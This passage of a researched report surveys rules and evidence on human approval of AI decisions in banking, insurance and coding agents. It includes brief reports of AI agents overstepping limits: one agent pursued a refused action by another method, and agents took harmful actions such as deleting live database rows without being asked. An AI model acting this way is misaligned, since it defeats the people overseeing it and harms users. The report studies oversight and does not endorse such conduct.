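The Board also dropped the draft's recommendation that firms adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final text, it warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This is an improvement, because a new analyst doesn't need to be told that closing alerts unread is the wrong way to clear a backlog, but an agent might, so permissions that are safe for the analyst could be too generous for the agent.

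The guidance is voluntary. According to DIGIT, the 12 practices are a flexible framework that firms can adapt to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risks. The guidance may still have some influence, because supervisors can draw on it when they question a bank. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the June draft, describes the practices as likely to influence supervisors.

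### Triggers in American and Singaporean guidance

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main regulator of national banks in the United States, published a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses the term "super intelligence" to mean AI. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology is. Its example is a basic rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps to draft internal documents.

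Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists factors that may determine how closely a person is involved, including the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, whether an action can be reversed and how many actions the system takes. A system that takes 200,000 actions a day can do more damage than one that takes 20, but it also leaves people less time to approve each action. The framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks, and most of its suggestions are worded as things a bank "may" or "could" do.

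Singapore's guidance is more specific about agents. In January 2026 the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which promotes and regulates the country's digital industries, published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It asks organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, and suggests several kinds:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently or making a payment
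- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's task
- limits that users set themselves, such as a maximum price for purchases.

A bank can't send every payment for approval, so it would have to combine the checkpoint for payments with a minimum amount.

None of these authorities appears to specify that amount. The Financial Stability Board's draft refers only to "a certain value", reports of the final version mention no sum, and neither the American factors nor Singapore's checkpoints include one. A single figure would be hard to choose because a £10,000 payment is large for a household but routine for a car manufacturer. Each bank therefore has to set its own figure based on its risk limits and the cost of errors.

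Since October 2024, British payment law has allowed a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud to delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it received the customer's order. That gives an analyst time to call the customer, though the rules don't require a person to make the decision.

### Solely automated decisions in EU law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is binding, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

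The article lets an organisation automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

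Article 22 therefore gives many people a right to human review after an automated decision, but doesn't guarantee that a person will make the decision. A lender can argue that the contract exception applies because it needs automatic decisions to handle thousands of online applications. But European data protection authorities interpret "necessary" strictly and expect an organisation to use a less intrusive method if one would work. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to clarify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

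Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a fraud control depends on how much the response harms the customer. A 24-hour hold on the kitchen deposit is probably not significant enough, but freezing the account that receives her wages could well be. The builder has no rights under the GDPR if the business is a company, because the regulation protects only individuals.

### When a score is itself the decision

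In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having one company produce a score and another act on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency.

A bank refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA what information it held and how it had used it. SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scores work, but treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, since it was the bank that refused the loan.

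The Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice was concerned that, if only the refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which produced the score but made no decision, or from the bank, which did not know how the score had been calculated.

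The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an organisation breaches it by making a decision that fits none of the exceptions, even if nobody complains. It left the German court to decide whether national law on credit scoring provided a valid exception.

A product's legal status therefore depends on how lenders use the score, even if the provider calls it "decision support". Suppose one lender refuses 98 of 100 applicants with a low score, while another asks for payslips and refuses only 60. The agency's score looks like the decision at the first lender, but less so at the second. The Court set no percentage, so a case between the two would be hard to predict. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores, if banks close customers' accounts based on those scores.

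In February 2025 the Court ruled on what a person can learn about such a score. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that providing a complex formula would not be enough. A decision is hard to contest without such an explanation.

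### What makes human involvement meaningful

Article 22 doesn't apply if a person takes a real part in the decision, so an organisation may be tempted to add a reviewer who does very little. In guidance revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said they want the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's output without any influence on the result doesn't count as taking part.

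In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that members of its risk team had reviewed the cases. The court held that the decisions were still automated, because Uber had not shown that the reviewers' role was more than symbolic. For example, it had not made clear what qualifications they had. An organisation that wants to rely on human review therefore needs evidence of it, such as records of what reviewers looked at and how often they disagreed with the system.

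The Financial Stability Board's draft describes oversight as meaningful when people have enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The European guidance leaves out incentive. The analyst looking at the builder's invoice needs a way to check the account number and the power to lift or extend a hold. But if the bank judges analysts only by how many cases they close in an hour, few will take the time to phone the builder. The draft suggests rewarding the quality of their decisions instead.

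Under the draft, firms should also look for suspicious patterns in reviews. One is that reviewers approve every recommendation unchanged, though that may be reasonable if the system is almost always right. Another is that they override a large share, which may mean the system is pursuing the wrong goal. Firms should also have staff who did not help build a system monitor it in use, because they are more likely to be objective.

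These tests cover whether a reviewer is able to reject a recommendation, but not how often reviewers notice a mistake. Researchers have measured how often they do in experiments and in real organisations.

### How the UK changed its rules in 2025

After leaving the EU, the UK kept Article 22 in its own law until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. The new rules have applied since 5 February 2026. In most cases, they allow solely automated decisions with significant effects, provided the organisation has some legal basis for using the data, tells people about the decision, and lets them comment on it, get a person to intervene, and contest it.

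The old approach still applies to sensitive data. An organisation can't make a significant automated decision that relies on someone's health records, for example, unless the person has explicitly consented or a narrow legal exception applies.

The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can add detail through regulations.

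The change makes less difference to lending than it appears to, because British lenders and EU lenders that rely on the contract exception both have to offer a human review after an automatic refusal. It matters more where an organisation has neither a contract with the person nor their consent, such as a company that screens tenants for landlords. That company would need a law authorising the decision in the EU, but in the UK it could rely on its own legitimate interests after weighing them against the tenant's.

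The Act also created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", including the prevention of crime, for which an organisation no longer has to weigh its interests against the individual's. But an organisation that relies on this list can't make a significant decision by automated means alone. If a bank's fraud team wants software to freeze accounts without human review, it needs another legal basis, which will often require that weighing.

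### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates certain uses of AI whether or not the final decision is automated. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

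Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A lender's staff could monitor automatic refusals and intervene when something looks wrong, although the GDPR would still apply to each refusal. The Act is stricter about software that identifies people from a distance, for example by matching faces on a camera to a database. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

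The Act lists the high-risk uses, and the list treats similar financial software differently:

| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Assessing an individual's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Assessing a company's creditworthiness | No |
| Detecting financial fraud | No |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for an individual's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for car or home insurance | No |
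| Deciding whether a person gets or keeps essential public benefits | Yes |

A system on the list can be exempt from the rules if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, so a provider can't avoid Article 14 by describing a credit score as preparation for a loan officer's decision.

If a bank's software cuts the credit limit of the decorator in the earlier example, the system that assessed him is high-risk. Because of the exception for fraud, Article 14 doesn't apply to a system that blocks a £10,000 payment to him, though the block may do him more harm. The exception has some justification, because fraud controls often have to act within seconds and customers benefit from them too. But that justifies a different form of oversight, such as quick appeals, rather than no oversight.

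The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 the EU's lawmakers agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Article 14 will therefore not cover credit scoring by EU banks until December 2027, but Article 22 of the GDPR already covers it.

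### A decision that only a clinician may make

Health insurers often have to approve a treatment before they will pay for it, and they can refuse if they consider it medically unnecessary. In California, a law in force since January 2025 reserves the decision that care is unnecessary for a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

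California's law lets software approve treatment. A wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal may leave a patient without care, and the insurer has a financial reason to refuse. In the approval formula, the two errors therefore have very different losses, and much of the loss from a wrong refusal falls on people other than the insurer. The Financial Stability Board gives the approval of a health insurance claim as an example of a decision that a person might make because accuracy matters more than speed. California's rule is a better use of reviewers' time because it lets them concentrate on cases where a patient might lose out.

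California generally requires insurers to decide requests within five business days, or 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat to health, so they cannot protect themselves by delaying. An insurer that refuses many requests therefore needs enough clinicians to review them in time.

An insurer could appear to comply with the law by having software draft every refusal and giving a doctor a few seconds to sign each one. The requirement to consider the patient's history makes this unlawful, but a regulator would need records of the reviews to prove it.

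### How the approaches compare

These rules combine three approaches, which fail in different ways.

| Approach | Example | When a person is involved | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | California's law on medical necessity | Before every refusal, delay or change | It misses harmful decisions that lawmakers did not think of |
| Risk-based trigger | The final guidance of the Financial Stability Board | Before the actions that the firm considers risky | The firm decides what is risky |
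| Review afterwards | The UK's 2025 Act | After the affected person asks | It helps only people who know about it and can wait |

Some laws combine approaches. The AI Act has a fixed list of uses but lets organisations choose how people oversee most of them. The GDPR starts with a general prohibition, but when an exception applies, it relies mainly on review after the decision.

The decorator's case shows that a review after the decision can come too late. Suppose his bank is in the UK and its software cuts his credit limit automatically. If the cut counts as a significant decision, he can ask for a person to review it. The review may take two weeks, and by then he has turned down a job because he couldn't buy the materials, which restoring the limit won't undo. A risk-based trigger would have helped him if the bank had required approval for cuts to self-employed customers' limits, but the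 bank might have considered only its own expected loss. A fixed list would have protected him only if lawmakers had included credit limits.

Review afterwards works better for the builder's payment because the customer learns about the hold at once, has a strong reason to call and can settle the matter in a few minutes. A law requiring approval for every such hold would be wasteful.

It seems sensible to keep the fixed list short, limited to decisions where a mistake could do serious harm that is hard to repair and where the organisation gains by refusing. Refusing medical care clearly qualifies, and closing someone's only bank account probably does too. Risk-based triggers suit the far more numerous actions whose danger depends on the amount, the customer and the system. A right to review afterwards should cover both groups, since reviewers also make mistakes.

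### The case against prescriptive rules

The financial industry generally prefers principles to detailed rules. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a trade body for large financial firms, asked the Financial Stability Board to keep its final guidance principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral. In particular, it didn't want the practices and case studies to become prescriptive requirements.

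There are good arguments for this position. A case study shows what worked at one firm, and other firms may have different customers and systems. Rules can also become outdated before firms finish implementing them. The Board itself abandoned the idea of "synthetic employees" after four months, and firms would have wasted a lot of effort if adopting the idea had been compulsory.

Requiring approval when the risk is low also takes reviewers away from more serious cases. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI. According to Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board have suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than keeping a person in the loop.

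A firm that decides when its AI system needs human approval pays for every review but may bear only part of the harm when a decision isn't reviewed. It may therefore require too few approvals, even if its calculations are correct. Accountability reduces this problem if the firm expects to pay for the harm, but that depends on whether the customer complains and can prove the firm was at fault. Accountability also helps less when compensation can't undo the damage, such as when a patient misses treatment.

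Prescriptive rules can also remain useful as technology changes. California's law specifies the decision it reserves for people and applies to any software, so it will still make sense when insurers replace their current models. Rules that set a technical requirement, such as a minimum confidence score, are much more likely to need rewriting.

A regulator could also require precise limits without setting them itself. Each bank would have to write down the amount above which an agent needs approval, explain how it chose that amount, and show that the agent stops there. If one bank set its limit at £5,000 and a similar bank chose £500,000, the supervisor could ask the second bank to justify the difference. Banks would still be free to adapt, but a general promise to involve people when the risk is high would no longer satisfy the guidance.

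Regulators can also take the milder option of publishing examples. In October 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its contact with industry and its programmes for testing AI. Examples are easier to update than rules and give smaller firms something to copy. But a cautious compliance department may treat every example as an instruction, which is the risk the trade body warned about.

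## How well people review the recommendations they approve

An analyst can have full authority to stop the builder's payment and still approve it without noticing that the account number is new. The law can require an organisation to give its reviewers authority and training, but finding out how many mistakes they catch requires measurement. In recent experiments, the share that reviewers caught ranged from about one in seven to most of them.

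### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the system recommends releasing the £10,000 and the invoice is fake. To stop the payment, the analyst needs information the system lacks, enough time to use it, the skill to recognise a fake invoice, the authority to refuse, and no reason to fear refusing.

An analyst who sees only the score and the data behind it can do little except repeat the calculation more slowly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Background information that the AI didn't have improved the radiologists' performance, but AI predictions did not improve it on average. For the builder's payment, the most useful background is an older invoice or a phone number.

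AI agents sometimes ask users to approve a command without showing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents with agents that work on a user's files, and found this problem in 31 of them. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves any code hidden inside.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how a reviewer's effort affects the share of errors it catches, using an AI reviewer because its effort is easier to control than a person's. The reviewer checked drafts that gave three figures for each of three companies, some with a planted error, and could look up a limited number of lines in the companies' accounts. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all with nine. People may do better or worse, but an analyst who has no time to check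 anything outside the screen is in the same position as the reviewer with no lookups.

The effect of skill is less clear. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on identification tasks where an AI system gave advice. When the advice was wrong on easy tasks, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Neither a background in AI nor a good score in the practice round made a clear difference, so the gap may come from how the academy selects or trains people.

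A reviewer can have formal authority over an AI system without controlling what it does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to let AI agents do, describes an interviewee who had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent continued by another method, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit those refusals had set. A bank's system should treat an analyst's refusal as applying to the payment itself, however the next request is worded.

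Extra work can deter people from refusing a recommendation, even if nobody reprimands them for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took more effort. If an analyst can approve a payment with one click but has to fill in a form to stop it, the bank is discouraging refusals, whatever its policy is.

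### How often reviewers catch a wrong recommendation

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent test. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, and in manual mode it asks the user's permission before running a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and approving it had no effect. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of those shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

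Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a person after the check would have raised the total blocked to 943. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, whereas the approval formula assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors whether the system is confident or not.

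Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automatic check, and it didn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked. The testers worked in an artificial project, so they had nothing of their own to lose.

Reviewers did much better in a legal experiment. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (July 2026) tested an assistant that checks whether a case meets each legal requirement for a default judgment, which is a court's ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. The assistant was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement. People who used it caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from the mistakes they accepted.

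*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured automation bias in pathology by counting errors that people would probably not have made without the AI. The rate was about 7%, though the AI improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but the sample may have been too small to show an effect. It did bring people's answers closer to the AI's when the AI was wrong.

Results vary between studies partly because of who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four used experts doing tasks from their own jobs. Many of the other nine paid online workers to judge things they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and these workers earn more by finishing quickly.

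The task probably matters as well. Reviewing was the whole job in the legal and medical experiments, while Anthropic's testers were trying to write software and the requests interrupted them. Only one request in each session was dangerous. A fraud analyst's work is somewhere in between, because reviewing payments is the job but most payments are genuine. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on oversight as either theoretical or based on artificial checking tasks, which is a partly fair criticism.

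A more accurate system can also make its reviewers less accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each with AI help. The recruiters with the more accurate AI put in less effort and judged the applicants less accurately than those with the weaker AI. A bank that improves its fraud model should measure its analysts' catch rate again, because the old figure may now be too high.

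### What people add to lending decisions

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of this research, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed greater gains. The combination also tended to do well where people alone were better than the AI.

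This is a demanding comparison, since a team that does better than its human member still counts as a failure if the AI alone would have beaten the team. The experiments also predate today's AI agents. But the result is a good reason to doubt that adding a reviewer always improves a decision.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether reviewers prevent discrimination. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in the summer of 2023. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned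 more if the applicants they chose had done well.

One group of professionals decided alone. Another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that following the advice might lead them to discriminate. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men.

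The professionals absorbed the bias without blindly obeying the AI, and they rejected a lot of good advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are protecting anyone. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

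Later field studies of real lenders are more encouraging. In *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), Wang, Zhang and Lu had loan evaluators work with an algorithm, and varied how much information the evaluators saw and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. The evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone. Tian Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gain came from a small number of cases where the evaluator noticed that the algorithm's reasons didn't fit together. Evaluators who saw the reasons barely changed how often they disagreed with the algorithm, but they chose better when to disagree. They rejected fewer creditworthy borrowers without approving significantly more bad loans. Evaluators who disagreed too often made the decisions worse.

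*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,490 small-business loans that 24 officers at a Chinese lender approved in 2024. The lender's AI model recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. An officer then meets the applicant online, usually for about 30 minutes, and makes the final decision. The average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 if the lender had followed the AI. But the officers reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

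The average overstates the value that officers added. They approved 27% more credit per loan than the AI recommended, but profit was only 9% higher, and the estimate assumes that borrowers would have defaulted as often on the AI's terms. The differences between loans are more informative. Officers added more value when they recorded facts that the model lacked, such as family support or the explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when the borrower came from their home town, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and during the busiest hours of the day.

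*My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* studied a large European savings bank where bankers had the final say over an AI's investment advice, and found that the bankers did not lower the quality of the advice. In a randomised experiment on car loans, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found in *Rise of the Machines* that an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than the human process, and that its default rate was 6.8% lower. But they compared software with people, and didn't test whether people make the software's decisions worse.

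The Chinese loan officers probably succeeded in large part because they spent half an hour with each applicant. A fraud analyst has a few minutes and may never speak to the customer, so the lending results may overstate how well fraud analysts review recommendations.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many requests start to approve them by habit, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Together with the falling refusal rate in the experiment, this difference suggests that many approvals are reflexive. It doesn't prove that people read plans and ignore commands, because most commands are harmless and a plan gives people more to disagree with.

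Many users avoid some or all of the requests. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review contributed to 105 of the 290 incidents, and in 80 of those the request had been approved automatically. Users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session.

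A system that learns from approvals can make the problem worse. If an analyst has approved 200 holds in a row, the software might treat this as a sign of trust and stop requesting approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may instead reflect fatigue or a deadline. The bank should check whether the approved holds were right before it lets the system skip a request.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

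### Claims denied in seconds

People can approve a recommendation with very little review. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a March 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica with The Capitol Forum, describes how this happened at Cigna, an American health insurer. Cigna's software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that the company accepted for it. When a claim didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial. Internal documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

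Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system speeds up payment for routine procedures, and it denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that nobody went without care, because the patients had already been treated.

The last point is fair, but those patients could still be left with the bill. The reply also doesn't explain what a doctor could examine in 1.2 seconds. Perhaps the match between diagnosis and treatment was so reliable that nobody needed to open the file, but then the signature added nothing to the decision and only made the denial look like a doctor's judgment.

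### A trader and 711 warnings

Citigroup's trading error of May 2022 is the best-documented case of a person clicking past warnings, though it did not involve AI. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the bank's London subsidiary a total of £61.6 million.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how a trader who wanted to sell shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, creating an order worth $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that should have shown the order's value. A data feed had failed, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

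A single pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks, which users can't override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all without scrolling down. The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the order. A second pop-up correctly showed that the remaining order was worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

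The bank's software sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after placing the order. The bank lost $48 million. Other staff could have stopped the sale sooner. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but didn't escalate them.

*The Citi fat finger fines and UI design*, a comment by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the screen may have trained traders over time to click through warnings. The second pop-up gave the total, which was more useful than 711 lines about its parts, but the trader approved it anyway. Better wording can't be relied on once people have learned to dismiss a message. The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block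 since 2013, and the London desk got one 11 days after the error.

### What approval rates can and can't show

A 98% approval rate can come from a good system or from careless reviewers. Suppose two banks each review 1,000 recommendations. At the first, the system is right 98% of the time and the reviewers catch all 20 mistakes, so they approve 980. At the second, the system is right only 90% of the time and the reviewers catch 20 of the 100 mistakes, so they also approve 980, including 80 that are wrong.

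With the same letters as in the approval formula, where *p* is the chance that a recommendation is right, *d* the share of errors that reviewers catch and *w* the share of correct recommendations they overturn:

approval rate = *p* × (1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*)

One known number can't determine three unknown ones. If the bank measures *d* and *w* separately, however, it can work out how often the system is right:

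*p* = (approval rate − 1 + *d*) / (*d* − *w*)

For the second bank this gives (0.98 − 1 + 0.2) / 0.2, or 90%. The approval rate is still useful as a warning sign. If it jumps from 90% to 99% in a week when neither the system nor the cases have changed, the reviewers have probably stopped checking the recommendations.

The best way to measure *d* is to plant errors in the queue, as Anthropic did, and make sure approving one has no effect. If the analysts catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. With 30 analysts who each review 120 cases a day, planting one error in every hundred cases gives the bank 100 results in three days. A reliable figure for a single analyst would take about four months, so the method is better for judging a team than for ranking its members. Anthropic's testers missed the most errors late in the shift, so the bank should plant errors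 then as well as earlier.

In a blind second review, another analyst judges the same case without seeing the recommendation or the first analyst's decision. This shows how often reviewers overturn correct recommendations, but careful people can disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 actions by AI agents as risky or not, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The bank therefore needs a third person, or the eventual outcome, to settle disagreements.

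A bank can also test how much its reviewers rely on the score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) tested this in college admissions with two models that placed 73% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the reviewers saw for each applicant. If decisions for the same applicant change with the score, the reviewers are following the software.

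| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | A sudden change in the system or its reviewers | Good systems and careless reviewers look the same |
| Planted errors | The share of errors that reviewers catch | Fake errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Blind second review | How often reviewers overturn correct recommendations | Careful people disagree |
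| Time per case | Whether anyone could have read the file | A file can be open while nobody reads it |
| Randomly chosen scores | How much reviewers rely on the score | It doesn't show whether they are right to |

Time per case is the easiest of these measures to collect, and it is most useful as a minimum. It can show that reviews were too short for anyone to have read the files, as with an average of 1.2 seconds, but even an average of five minutes doesn't prove that anyone read them.

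### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most obvious remedy is to send people fewer, better-chosen requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* contrasts a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that reviewers' limited attention should go where it does most good. That argument is based on modelling, but the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports it. However, the filter may remove cases that people should have reviewed. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are. A bank that shortens the queue should keep sending analysts a random sample of the cases that would otherwise skip review.

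Another remedy is to have the analyst record a judgment before seeing the recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and similar designs with 199 people. The designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than ordinary explanations did, but people disliked the most effective ones. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who first recorded their own findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The method therefore makes reviewers more independent, but not always more accurate. Because it takes longer, it suits large payments better than routine ones. It also lets the bank see how often the recommendation changed the analyst's mind, and whether the change was an improvement.

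The evidence for requiring reasons is less direct. The Chinese loan officers had to explain every decision in writing, and those who recorded more information about the borrower added more value, though the effect was small and may not have come from the writing. A bank that asks for reasons only when an analyst overrides the system makes overriding harder than approving. It would be better to ask for only a sentence on every override and on a random sample of approvals. Showing analysts the software's reasons also seems to help. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators at an Asian microloan company made better decisions when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations.

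Evidence that attention fades supports rotating reviewers. Anthropic's testers got worse as their sessions went on, and Chen and colleagues found that officers added less value at peak times and around national holidays. Moving analysts to other work after an hour or two should help, as should assigning cases at random so that nobody handles a friend's loan. But Citigroup's alerts went unanswered on a morning when another desk was covering. Rotation works only if the replacements know which alerts matter and how to respond.

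Changing how reviewers are paid or judged may have a larger effect, though not always the intended one. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to judge officers explicitly on how their loans performed as well as on how many they approved. Afterwards, personal ties and targets harmed officers' decisions less, and information from the interviews improved them more. But distrust of the algorithm and fatigue harmed decisions more, perhaps because officers felt more pressure to prove their worth.

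### Whether to keep a person in the loop

In May 2026, executives at the Financial Stability Board and the Bank of England voiced doubts about the human in the loop, as Alexander reported. The Board's June draft gives practical grounds for those doubts. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the draft notes that an AI agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them, so people can't realistically approve each one. The draft favours having people set boundaries for agents while other AI systems monitor the agents and alert staff when something drifts.

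Experiments on human review strengthen this argument. A reviewer who catches 5% of what the software misses adds very little protection. The organisation may also feel safer than it is and neglect its limits and other safeguards, while the reviewer is left to take the blame.

But the loan studies also show that people can improve on good software when they have information it lacks. A person can also ring the customer, notice that a whole group of cases looks odd, or ask whether the system should be making this kind of decision at all. Without such a check, software at Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud. Anthropic has the strongest evidence against routine approval, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The Board's final guidance in October also kept human approval for actions that meet clear risk-based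 triggers.

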